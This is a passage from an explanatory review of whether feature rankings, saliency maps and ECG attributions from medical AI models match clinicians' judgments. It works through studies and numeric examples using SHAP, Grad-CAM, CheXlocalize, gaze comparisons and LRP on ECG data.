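Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.5, so only the explanations for symptoms did clearly better than chance. Some rejections were nearly unanimous. For example, 12 of the 13 experts rejected the statement about how a family history of the disease affects the contracted diameter of the left ventricle.

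Pičulin and colleagues point out that the experts agreed least with the model's explanations for the diameter of the left atrium, the one measure the model did not predict better than they did. Experts may be able to spot the explanations of a poor model, but they also accepted fewer than half of the statements about the contracted left ventricle, where the model's error was half theirs. The wording of the statements may partly explain this, since an expert could correctly deny that a feature causes a change even if the model uses it to predict one.

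### Sets of sufficient reasons

Some feature-based explanations select a set of features instead of ranking them. An abductive explanation, for example, is a set of the patient's feature values that guarantees the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal, meaning that dropping any value from it would break the guarantee.

Suppose an alarm goes off when a patient has at least two of three findings: high lactate, low blood pressure and fast breathing. For a patient with all three, any two are enough to set it off, so each of the three pairs is an abductive explanation. None of the findings ranks above the others. The model's rule guarantees that each pair is enough, with no averaging over baselines.

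Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use these sets to test whether a model reasons like a clinician. They start from "critical" findings, which are enough on their own for a clinician to make the diagnosis. Suppose low blood pressure were critical in the alarm example. Under their strict criterion, the model is aligned on a patient only if every abductive explanation includes low blood pressure. The model fails because lactate and fast breathing would set off the alarm without it. The model passes their relaxed criterion, which requires low blood pressure in at least one explanation.

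Sonna and Grastien's algorithm removes the critical findings from the patient's record and checks whether the remaining values still guarantee the prediction. If they do, the prediction didn't require the critical findings, and the model fails the strict test. Sonna and Grastien tested three simple models on public datasets for breast cancer and heart disease. All three made the expected diagnosis in every critical case. In the breast cancer data, even the best-aligned model passed the strict test in only about 14% of the 180 critical cases. In the heart disease data, the best-aligned model passed in more than 94% of the 37 critical cases.

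These figures are not evidence about clinicians, because no clinician supplied the critical findings. Sonna and Grastien searched the training data for combinations that occurred only in patients with a positive diagnosis, and they acknowledge that such rules need clinical validation. Their breast cancer rule, for example, treats cell nuclei with few indentations and an even texture as sufficient for a diagnosis of cancer. These are reassuring signs, and a pathologist would probably have noticed the mistake. The labels were probably reversed, because the paper reports 357 positive cases, which is the number of benign tumours in this widely used dataset.

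Still, abductive explanations could avoid one of SHAP's problems. In the earlier example, conditional SHAP gave lactate half the credit even though the model used only hourly observations. Hourly observations would be the only abductive explanation, as long as the method allows for patients who have high lactate but aren't on hourly observations. If it considered only the combinations in the hospital's past records, high lactate would also guarantee the prediction and count as a second explanation.

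### Which ranking is the model's?

A comparison with a clinician's list assumes that the model has one ranking to compare. Brankovic and colleagues tested this with records from two Australian hospitals. One set of models predicted whether an adult on a ward would trigger a deterioration alert within 8 hours, and the other whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They explained the same neural networks with SHAP and with deep Taylor decomposition, a method that works backwards through a network and divides each neuron's output among its inputs. In the first training run, the two methods gave these top fives for the deterioration model, averaged over patients:

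| Rank | SHAP | Deep Taylor decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen saturation | Number of vital signs recorded |
| 2 | Length of stay | Length of stay |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Oxygen saturation |
| 4 | Number of vital signs recorded | Systolic blood pressure |
| 5 | Oxygen flow rate | Oxygen flow rate |

The two methods share the same top five variables, but the rank correlation within the five is only 0.3. A nurse who thinks oxygen saturation matters most would probably like the SHAP list but might distrust the other, which starts with how often staff took measurements, even though both lists describe the same network. For the readmission network, the two methods shared only three of their top five variables.

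Explanations for individual patients also diverged quickly below the top variable. Across different models, methods and training runs, the top variable was the same in 84% of the deterioration cases. The top two matched, in either order, in 20%, and the top three in less than 3%. For readmissions, the top variable matched in 55% of cases and the top two in less than 1%. These figures don't separate the effect of changing the method from the effect of changing the model. But a hospital that changed its software could give clinicians quite different lists for the same patients.

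SHAP explanations of a neural network and of a model made of decision trees agreed more often on whether a variable raised or lowered the prediction when that variable was more important. In the deterioration data, they agreed 99% of the time for the top variable, 86% for the top five and 58% for all variables.

In the deterioration data, the hospital's system had also recorded which measurement triggered each alert, so the explanations could be compared with the actual triggers. Among correctly predicted alerts, the variable ranked highest matched the later trigger in 48% of cases for SHAP on the tree model, 69% for SHAP on the neural network and 73% for deep Taylor decomposition. Many mismatches occurred because the explanation ranked length of stay first, which cannot trigger an alert. Excluding those cases, the match was 75–80% for all three. This is useful to a nurse who wants to know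 what to watch, but it does not show that the explanations are faithful to the model, since a model may really rely on length of stay to predict a fall in oxygen.

The choice of model and method can also change how well an explanation seems to match expert opinion. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, a companion paper by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, compared lists of the top five predictors of readmission with predictors that senior health administrators had suggested. They counted at least three of the suggested predictors in the lists from SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, but only one among the largest coefficients of a logistic regression. They found this surprising, because clinicians tend to trust logistic regression the most.

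Retraining can change how an explanation ranks variables, even when the explanation method and type of model stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes 50 models trained on breast cancer data. Two features, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, had a correlation of 0.98, and their SHAP order flipped 48% of the time. Each ranking was faithful to its own model, but a pathologist who ranked perimeter above area would agree with only about half of the models, for reasons unrelated to medicine.

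Rankings are sometimes more stable. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk* compared three types of model for predicting whether a lump in the thyroid is cancerous. The same six predictors ranked highest in all three, with microcalcifications first, and only the fourth and fifth swapped places. But within the logistic regression model, rankings by SHAP value and by coefficient correlated at 0.85, so even a simple model can have more than one reasonable ranking. Agreement between a clinician's ranking and a model's is more convincing if it holds across several methods and training runs.

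### Asking an expert to approve the list

Many researchers skip the separate ratings and show an expert the finished explanation. This is quicker, and an expert may catch an obvious mistake. But experts can find a sensible reason for almost any list of clinical variables, especially when developers chose the candidates because doctors already consider them relevant.

*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of a faster way to estimate Shapley values and applies both to a model that predicts hospital deaths among emergency patients. An emergency physician reviewed the leading features and found them plausible and consistent with clinical understanding, which the researchers cite as support for both versions. Yet the two top tens, averaged over patients, shared only age and complicated hypertension. Two top tens drawn at random from the 56 variables would share 1.8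 on average. One list included heart rate, respiration rate, temperature and oxygen saturation, while the other had none of these and included AIDS, drug abuse, fainting and abdominal pain. We therefore can't tell from the physician's approval which list described the model better, or whether either did.

Suppose experts approve 95% of the lists that describe a model correctly and 85% of those that do not. If half of all lists are correct, an expert's approval raises the chance that a list is correct from 50% to only 53%. A rejection would raise the chance that the list is wrong from 50% to 75%, but researchers rarely report that an expert rejected their explanation.

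A clinically sensible list of features can even distract from a problem with the model. In *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* (2026), one of the model's strongest features was a diagnosis code for delirium. The code is clearly relevant to delirium, and the paper says the pattern supports the model's clinical face validity. But it also recognises that the model is better suited to detecting delirium from routine hospital data than to giving an early warning. An expert who asked only whether each feature was relevant could easily have missed this limitation.

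Some evaluations do not test whether the explanation's ranking matches the clinicians'. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports that ten cardiologists and internists rated SHAP summary plots 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and usefulness. One comment praised the plots for highlighting "the most important risk drivers", but the clinicians could not know whether the model relied most on these variables. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores a model as more interpretable and trustworthy if the features identified as important are the ones experts would expect, such as haemoglobin and ferritin for iron deficiency. This score also does not show whether the model relies on those features, so a misleading explanation could raise it by listing ferritin for a model that ignores it.

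Blinded ratings avoid much of this problem because clinicians who have not seen the model's list cannot adjust their answers to fit it, and they must also rate features the model ignores. If a study can only show finished explanations, it should at least give clinicians alternatives they can reject, as in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), where six clinicians chose between SHAP plots from two prostate cancer models. Researchers could also mix in lists with the variables shuffled, without telling clinicians which lists are real. If clinicians approve the shuffled lists just as often, their approval of the real ones is not evidence of a match.

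## Do heat maps on medical images fall where clinicians look?

A saliency map scores every pixel of an image by importance. Radiologists can't rank a hundred thousand pixels this way, so researchers usually compare the map with a radiologist's outline of the abnormality, and sometimes with a recording of the radiologist's gaze.

### Scoring a map against an outline

Suppose we divide a chest X-ray into 16 squares, and a saliency map for pneumonia scores each square from 0 to 1. A radiologist has outlined the four squares in bold.

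| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.7** | **0.3** |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | **0.8** | **0.4** |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

An outline only says whether a square is in or out, so the researcher picks a threshold and keeps the squares that score at least that much. With a threshold of 0.5, the map keeps B2, C2, B3 and C3, and two of these are in the outline. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area that they cover between them:

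$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|}=\frac{2}{6}=0.33$$

Here *M* is the set of squares the map keeps and *R* is the radiologist's outline. An IoU of 1 means they are identical.

The IoU depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps seven squares, including all four in the outline, and the IoU rises to 4/7, or 0.57. Raising it to 0.75 keeps only two squares, and the IoU falls to 0.2. Some researchers fix the threshold at half the maximum score. Others use Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates bright pixels from dim ones. Others try many thresholds and report the best result, which overstates the overlap if they choose the threshold using the same images they report results on.

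The pointing game needs no threshold because it uses only the pixel with the map's highest score. The map scores a hit if that pixel is inside the outline, and the hit rate is the share of images with a hit. In the example, the highest score is at B3, just outside the outline, so the map gets a miss, the same result as if the highest score were in the patient's shoulder.

A third measure is the share of relevance inside the outline. The scores in the bold squares add up to 2.2 and those in the whole image to 5.0, so the share is 44%. The outline covers 25% of the image, so a map that spread its scores evenly would get 25%. An uninformative map does better on this measure when the outline is larger. The same is true of the hit rate, because a random point is more likely to land in a large outline.

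### The CheXlocalize benchmark

CheXlocalize, a 2022 benchmark built on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, compared saliency maps with radiologists on all but the last of these measures. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists, who were told which findings each X-ray showed, then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their scores against the first two radiologists' outlines show how well human experts do the same task.

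The benchmark's developers tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on convolutional networks, the type of image network Grad-CAM was designed for. Grad-CAM on a network called DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its IoU was on average 24% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower.

The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For lung lesions, such as nodules, the IoU was 76% below the radiologists'. The network detected medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an area under the curve of 0.97, but the map's peak fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may partly explain this, since a feeding tube is only a few millimetres wide.

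Radiologists' outlines also differ from one another. The three radiologists' average IoU was highest, at 0.72, for an enlarged heart, which has fairly clear edges. For consolidation, a hazy white area where fluid or pus fills part of the lung, the map's IoU was more than twice theirs. But the map's hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding. The map's higher IoU on consolidation is probably due more to differences in how radiologists draw the edge of a hazy area than to the quality of the map. The hit rate seems the better measure for findings like this, because radiologists can agree on where the problem is but draw its edges differently.

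### Have newer models closed the gap?

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on the CheXlocalize X-rays, among others. The vision transformer is a newer design that cuts the image into small patches and uses attention to combine them. On 520 findings that radiologists had also marked, the Grad-CAM hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

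Vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with text, have not done better. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven without further training on the task. The best, CARZero, had a hit rate of 33% on CheXlocalize and an IoU of only 16%, even at the threshold that gave the highest score. CLIP, trained on everyday images, had a hit rate of 3%. Models that recognised findings better also tended to locate them better.

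In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid an 8-by-8 grid over each CheXlocalize film, told a general-purpose model which finding was present and asked it which square showed the finding best. They counted a square as a hit if at least half of it was inside the outline.

| Who or what located the finding | Average hit rate over nine findings |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
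| Grad-CAM on a convolutional network | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma, a medical model | 17.7% |
| Random squares | 11.9% |

More recent language models may well do better. But a model's answer to "where is it?" differs from a saliency map. A model could point to the right square and still have based its diagnosis on something else in the image.

### Seven radiologists and a muscle disease

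*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) collected both overlap scores and opinions of the maps, whereas CheXlocalize didn't record what radiologists thought. Distal myopathies are inherited diseases that weaken muscles, and the affected muscles look abnormally bright on a magnetic resonance scan. The model distinguished affected from healthy scans with 95% accuracy, and its built-in attention mechanism produced the saliency maps.

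A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased areas on five scans, and seven other radiologists, most of them residents or clinical researchers, did the same. The researchers then calculated the share of each map's relevance that fell inside the senior radiologist's outline, and also a ranking score. For an outline of 1,000 pixels, the ranking score is the fraction of the map's 1,000 most relevant pixels that fall inside it. To score each of the other radiologists, they treated that radiologist's outline as a map in which every pixel inside counts equally.

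| Comparison (averages over five scans) | Share of relevance inside | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Seven radiologists against the senior radiologist's outlines | 0.48 to 0.97 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Saliency maps against the senior radiologist's outlines | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Saliency maps against the seven radiologists' outlines | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.13 to 0.48 |

The paper's text gives the lowest share in the last row as 0.05, but one radiologist's scores average 0.03.

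Abbaspour Onari and colleagues contrast the first row with the last, but the two ranges are not directly comparable. The first row gives the share of each radiologist's outline that lay inside the senior radiologist's, so a small, safe outline scores high. The last row gives the share of the map's relevance that lay inside each radiologist's outline, so a large outline scores high. The radiologist who matched the maps best (0.41) matched the senior radiologist worst (0.48), and probably drew the largest outlines. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because both use the senior radiologist's outlines as the reference. The maps scored lower than all seven radiologists on the share of relevance. They scored higher than five of them on the ranking score, but outlining only part of the diseased muscle lowers that score, however accurate the outline is.

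The scores also varied widely from scan to scan. The senior radiologist's outline contained 80% of the map's relevance on one scan and 6% on another. On the scan with 80%, the outline by one of the seven radiologists contained none of it. With only five scans, the averages are very uncertain.

The radiologists' comments were more consistent. They complained about "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest", maps that covered only one side when they expected symmetry, and colours that did not line up with the anatomy. A few called individual maps meaningful or fairly useful, and one map helped them tell healthy muscle from diseased, but none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five of the seven said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust, although it was right about 95% of the time. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging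 are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, and this study had seven radiologists. Still, their complaints fit the low overlap scores.

### Comparing maps with gaze

A gaze recording includes comparisons that an outline leaves out, such as a look at the healthy lung. A heat map that highlights both lungs might therefore match a radiologist's gaze better than it matches the outline.

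Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, tested this on 1,083 chest X-rays that one radiologist had read while a device tracked their gaze. They trained several models to sort the films into normal, pneumonia and heart failure, without showing them the gaze data. They then rescaled each saliency map and gaze map to add up to 1 and compared the two in three ways. One is the Jensen-Shannon similarity:

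$$\mathrm{JSS}=1-\tfrac12\sum_u P(u)\log_2\frac{P(u)}{A(u)}-\tfrac12\sum_u Q(u)\log_2\frac{Q(u)}{A(u)}$$

*P*(*u*) and *Q*(*u*) are the saliency and gaze at pixel *u*, and *A*(*u*) is their average. The similarity is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap. A second measure, based on chi-square, also adds up the differences pixel by pixel. The third is the ordinary correlation, which is high when the two maps tend to be brighter than their own averages at the same pixels.

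These measures can give very different results for the same data. Suppose a radiologist divides their gaze between four regions in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while a saliency map gives the same regions 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The Jensen-Shannon similarity is 0.95, which suggests near-perfect agreement, but the correlation is zero because the radiologist looked just as much, on average, at the regions where the map is brighter as at those where it is dimmer.

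The result was similar for Vision Mamba, a model that reads an image as a sequence of patches. Its maps had a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.82 to the radiologist's gaze but a correlation of −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the maps covered the right region but with the wrong intensities. The four-region example suggests that both maps may instead have been spread so widely that they would overlap wherever the radiologist looked. Comparing each saliency map with the gaze recorded on a different patient's film would help distinguish these explanations.

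The accuracy figures are another reason for doubt:

| Model | Similarity to gaze | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba | 0.82 | 64% |
| Vision transformer, mostly frozen | 0.65 | 74% |
| Vision transformer, fully trained | 0.48 | 81% |

In a mostly frozen network, only a small part is trained on X-rays, and the rest stays as it was after training on everyday photographs. Full training made the transformer better at diagnosis but moved its maps further from the radiologist's gaze. The most convincing match came from ResNet50, an older convolutional network, with maps made by Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The maps' correlation with gaze was about 0.35, and the network's accuracy was 79%.

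A correlation of 0.35 may be respectable, since *Eyes on the Image* (2025), which describes a model trained with gaze data, lists 0.20 to 0.40 as acceptable for radiology. It also gives the typical Jensen-Shannon divergence between two radiologists as about 0.45, which is a similarity of 0.55. By that standard, Vision Mamba's heat maps matched the radiologist's gaze much better than another radiologist's gaze would. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from differently prepared gaze maps. Even so, it is hard to believe that the least accurate model produced the heat maps closest to expert gaze.

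One radiologist's gaze is also a weak reference, because the gaze paths of radiologists reading the same film agree only moderately. Where radiologists look also depends on the finding and the task. Lee and colleagues found that radiologists examined all of both lungs when assessing hazy areas but concentrated on the top and edges of the lungs for a pneumothorax. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 16 radiologists looked at the same real X-rays twice, first to make a diagnosis and later to decide whether each image was real or computer-generated. A score for how well their fixations agreed fell from 0.69 to 0.53. A fair comparison with a pneumonia model therefore needs gaze from radiologists who were looking for pneumonia.

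### Why a map might miss

When a saliency map misses the abnormality, the model may be relying on something else, which is the problem saliency maps are supposed to reveal. The model may also be relying on the abnormality while the method draws the map badly, or both may have gone wrong. All three produce the same low score, so developers may throw out a good model if they assume the map is right, or keep one that depends on a shortcut if they assume it is wrong.

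The 36% hit rate for medical devices in CheXlocalize is compatible with two explanations. The network may have recognised the tubes themselves, and Grad-CAM's large cells blurred their position. Or it may have learned that patients with tubes tend to be very ill and to have their X-rays taken in bed, and detected signs of illness or of a bedside X-ray instead.

Chapagai and colleagues' two models were almost equally accurate on the NIH films, with areas under the curve of 0.847 and 0.837, but the transformer's Grad-CAM maps were much worse at locating findings than the other model's. The researchers also explained the transformer's predictions with LIME and SHAP, and measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Across predictions, the LIME and SHAP measurements correlated moderately with each other (0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM's correlated only weakly with either (0.08 to 0.22).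 The transformer's poor localisation score is therefore probably due at least partly to Grad-CAM itself.

In the muscle study, the researchers blurred each scan step by step, once starting with the areas the map ranked highest and once starting with the lowest. If the map shows what the model uses, starting with the highest should damage the prediction much sooner. The average difference between the two orders was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The radiologists were right that the maps highlighted the wrong places, but the maps show what the model uses so poorly that we can't conclude it used the wrong places too.

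A heat map can also score poorly because of the reference it is compared with. If the reference outlines a pneumothorax on one side, a map that highlights both lungs would score lower, even if it reflected the radiologist's reasoning fairly well.

### Why a map might hit

A model can score a hit on some findings without looking at the image. An enlarged heart, for example, fills much of the middle of the chest. On films showing one, GPT-4 consistently chose a central square and scored 89%. GPT-5 varied its choice more from film to film, as the radiologists' outlines did, but scored 72%. When Gosai and colleagues turned off the randomness in MedGemma's answers, it chose one of the same two squares 97% of the time, whatever the finding. A high hit rate for an enlarged heart is therefore weak evidence that a model has examined the heart.

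A saliency map can also overlap the area clinicians marked because the model used a shortcut next to the disease, such as the chest drain beside a pneumothorax. Each cell in the last layer of a convolutional network responds to a wide area of the image around it, so heat over the left lung base does not guarantee that the model used evidence from there. Checking this requires ablation, which means removing or masking the region and measuring how the model's output changes. Overlap scores do not include this test.

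A plausible map also doesn't mean that the prediction is right. Chapagai and colleagues examined thousands of cases in which their models reported a finding. Between 47% and 66% of these findings were wrong, depending on the model and hospital. For each case, they divided the share of the map's relevance that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. The same calculation for the outline in the 16-square example gives 0.44 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.8. For DenseNet-121, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and incorrect findings.

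This test is lenient, since a map can fall on the chest and still miss the disease. It is close to what a busy doctor can check at a glance, but it hardly separated the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 at two hospitals in Hanoi. The model's own confidence scored higher in all three cases, at 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

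The way Grad-CAM calculates its map helps explain why. In a network like DenseNet-121, the map's values, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, add up to the model's score for the finding, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore shows how the score is spread over the image and is not an independent check on it. When the model gives a high pneumonia score to a patient without pneumonia, something in the chest has usually produced that score, and the map highlights it just as it would highlight real pneumonia.

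In Hanoi, 57% of the findings that DenseNet-121 reported were false. Keeping only the half whose heat maps were most concentrated on the chest reduced this to 50%, while keeping the half the model was most confident in reduced it to 42%. At the NIH, selecting findings by heat map raised the false share from 64% to 65%.

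## Do explanations of heart and brain recordings point to the parts clinicians read?

A cardiologist reads an electrocardiogram (ECG) beat by beat. Each beat begins with a small P wave as the upper chambers of the heart activate. A tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the lower chambers activate, and then a rounded T wave as they recover. A PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS) longer than 200 milliseconds means the electrical signal is reaching the lower chambers late (atrioventricular block). If the ST segment, the nearly flat stretch between the QRS and the T wave, is too high or too low, the heart muscle may be short of blood (ischemia). A QRS wider than 120 milliseconds, with an M shape in certain leads, suggests a block in the right bundle branch, one of the two pathways that carry the signal through the lower chambers.

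An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and the people who read it look for rhythms as well as single waves. Sleep technicians assign each 30-second segment of a night's recording to a sleep stage, partly by its dominant rhythm. Deep sleep, for example, has large, slow delta waves, and a lighter stage has short bursts of faster waves called spindles. Neurologists also consider where on the head a rhythm appears. The alpha rhythm is strongest at the back of the head in a healthy person at rest.

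These conventions make recordings well suited to testing explanations. The ST segment comes at the same point in every heartbeat, whereas pneumonia can be almost anywhere in the lungs, so each X-ray needs its own outline. Few researchers take advantage of this. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 213 studies of explanations in cardiology. In 43% of them, the researchers did not validate the explanations, and only 11% involved clinical experts.

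Other studies inspect some saliency maps and judge whether they make sense. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) reports that its maps correspond strongly to known patterns of electrical activation, based largely on visual inspection and on how much relevance each lead received. A map that only highlighted the tallest waves might pass this kind of inspection, because the diagnosis often depends partly on the tallest wave.

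### Comparing maps with cardiologists' marks

*Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images* (2025) compared a model with two cardiologists on 20 recordings, half of them showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The model cuts each lead into short patches and uses attention to combine them. Each cardiologist chose the 20 patches most relevant to the diagnosis, and the researchers compared these with the 20 that had the highest attention scores. On average, the model's top 20 included about four of one cardiologist's choices (20.5%) and seven of the other's (36.0%). The two cardiologists agreed on only about eight (41.8%). A model could therefore match one cardiologist almost as well as a colleague would and still miss most of that cardiologist's choices.

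In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark the relevant parts of 20 other recordings without seeing the labels or the model's predictions. The model classified 400-millisecond stretches of ECG as normal or abnormal with 83% accuracy. Of four attribution methods, Integrated Gradients matched the experts' marks best, with a Dice score of 0.47. This score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two marked areas, so identical marks score 1.

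A score of 0.47 may be no better than that of a map that highlights the whole signal. If the experts marked 30% of the signal, such a map would score 2 × 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 0.46. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest average score on these same recordings. The rank correlation between relevance and the experts' marks, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was only 0.18.

Dobiczek and colleagues examined one recording closely and noticed that the relevance dropped sharply wherever the trace crossed the zero line. It also stayed low on the T wave, which is broad and shallow but was clinically relevant. They suspected that the method assigns more relevance to tall, sharp waves, but one recording is not enough to establish this.

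### Thirteen methods and four heart conditions

Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, looked for the same pattern across a whole dataset. They trained four convolutional networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of about 21,800 ten-second ECGs. Each network detected one condition: atrioventricular block, ischemia, right bundle branch block or left bundle branch block. All four were accurate, with areas under the curve between 0.93 and 0.99. Two cardiologists then turned diagnostic guidelines into masks over a standard heartbeat, covering the PR interval for atrioventricular block, the ST segment for ischemia and the QRS complex for both bundle branch blocks.

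The researchers applied 13 gradient-based attribution methods to recordings that the networks had correctly identified as abnormal. They took two heartbeats from each recording, stretched them to the same length and pooled the scores over all beats and leads. Coverage is the share of the positive relevance that falls inside the mask. Random noise also puts some relevance there, 38.1% in the case of ischemia, so they rescaled coverage to take account of chance:

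$$\mathrm{NCov}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}-\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{random}}}{100-\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{random}}}\times 100$$

A method scores 0% if it does no better than noise and 100% if all its relevance is inside the mask. A negative score means it tends to place less relevance than noise would on the part a cardiologist would read.

One of the methods was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through each layer to assign relevance to parts of the input. For ischemia, a common version called LRP-ε put only 4.6% of its relevance on the ST segment, a normalised coverage of (4.6 − 38.1) ÷ (100 − 38.1), or −54%. A variant with a small sign adjustment put 63.8% of its relevance on the ST segment.

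| Method | Correlation with signal height | AV block | Ischemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, sign-adjusted | 0.16 | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% |
| Gradient × sign | 0.08 | 47.7% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Gradient × input | 0.57 | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% |
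| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| The ECG trace itself | 1.00 | −33.1% | −4.8% | 42.3% | 21.5% |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition, and eight of these did worst on ischemia. Only gradient × input and the three sign-adjusted methods stayed above chance on all four conditions. LRP-ε looked nearly perfect on bundle branch blocks but fell below chance on at least one other condition, so testing it on bundle branch blocks alone would have been misleading.

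Even the high scores for bundle branch blocks are weaker evidence of agreement with clinicians than they appear. The mask covers the whole QRS complex, which includes the tallest point of the heartbeat, the R peak, and the highest-scoring methods tended to concentrate their relevance there. A cardiologist recognises a bundle branch block by the width and shape of the complex, but a map that highlights only the peak still gets a perfect coverage score.

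### Why relevance follows the height of the trace

Many attribution methods multiply the signal's value at each point by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model is to that point. Suppose an ischemia model's score is the height of the R peak minus 4 times the height of the ST segment, both in millivolts. The model is four times as sensitive to the ST segment as to the R peak, and a lower ST segment raises the score. A patient has an R peak of 1.2 mV and an ST segment of −0.1 mV.

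| Method | ST segment | R peak | ST segment's share of positive relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −4 | 1 | 0% |
| Gradient × input | −4 × −0.1 = 0.4 | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 | 25% |
| Gradient × sign | −4 × −1 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 80% |

Multiplying by the input gives the R peak most of the credit because it is 12 times as tall. The sign adjustment replaces the signal's value with +1 if it is above zero and −1 if it is below, which removes the effect of height but keeps the direction. The plain gradient ignores both height and direction, so it gives a lowered ST segment a negative score, which does not count as evidence for ischemia. This may partly explain why the plain gradient fell below chance on ischemia even though its correlation with signal height was only 0.07.

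LRP does not look like a multiplication by the input, but in many networks it amounts to one. It divides the relevance *R*<sub>j</sub> of each neuron among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_k a_k w_{kj}$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the value of input *i*, *w*<sub>ij</sub> is its weight in neuron *j*, and *z*<sub>j</sub> is the neuron's total input. Suppose each neuron's relevance is its total input times its gradient, *z*<sub>j</sub>*g*<sub>j</sub>. Then *z*<sub>j</sub> cancels, leaving *a*<sub>i</sub> times the sum of *w*<sub>ij</sub>*g*<sub>j</sub>, which is the input times its own gradient. The same step applies at each layer down to the ECG. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed this equivalence for networks built from piecewise linear functions, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods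 for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extended it to other networks with a modified gradient.

LRP-ε adds a number, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value near zero, and both proofs assume ε is negligible. Gumpfer and colleagues set it to half the standard deviation of the signal. A value this large shrinks the relevance passing through weakly activated neurons, which may be why LRP-ε did much worse on ischemia than gradient × input.

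Integrated Gradients multiplies the model's averaged gradients by the difference between the signal and a baseline. If the baseline is a flat line at zero, this difference is the height of the signal. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with signal height, the highest of the 13 methods. Multiplying by height makes some correlation inevitable, so the low coverage of the ST segment is better evidence of a problem than the correlation is.

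The fault could lie with the method or the baseline. In the example, gradient × input correctly measures how much each part adds to the score compared with a flat line. But a cardiologist would compare the patient with a normal heartbeat, which also has an R peak. If a normal beat has an R peak of 1.2 and an ST segment of 0, the ST segment accounts for the whole 0.4 difference in score and the R peak for none. The sign-adjusted scores come closer to the cardiologist's view, but they no longer add up to the difference between two predictions. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) changes the recording instead, by colour-coding the ECG before it enters the model.

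### Plausibility without a test of faithfulness

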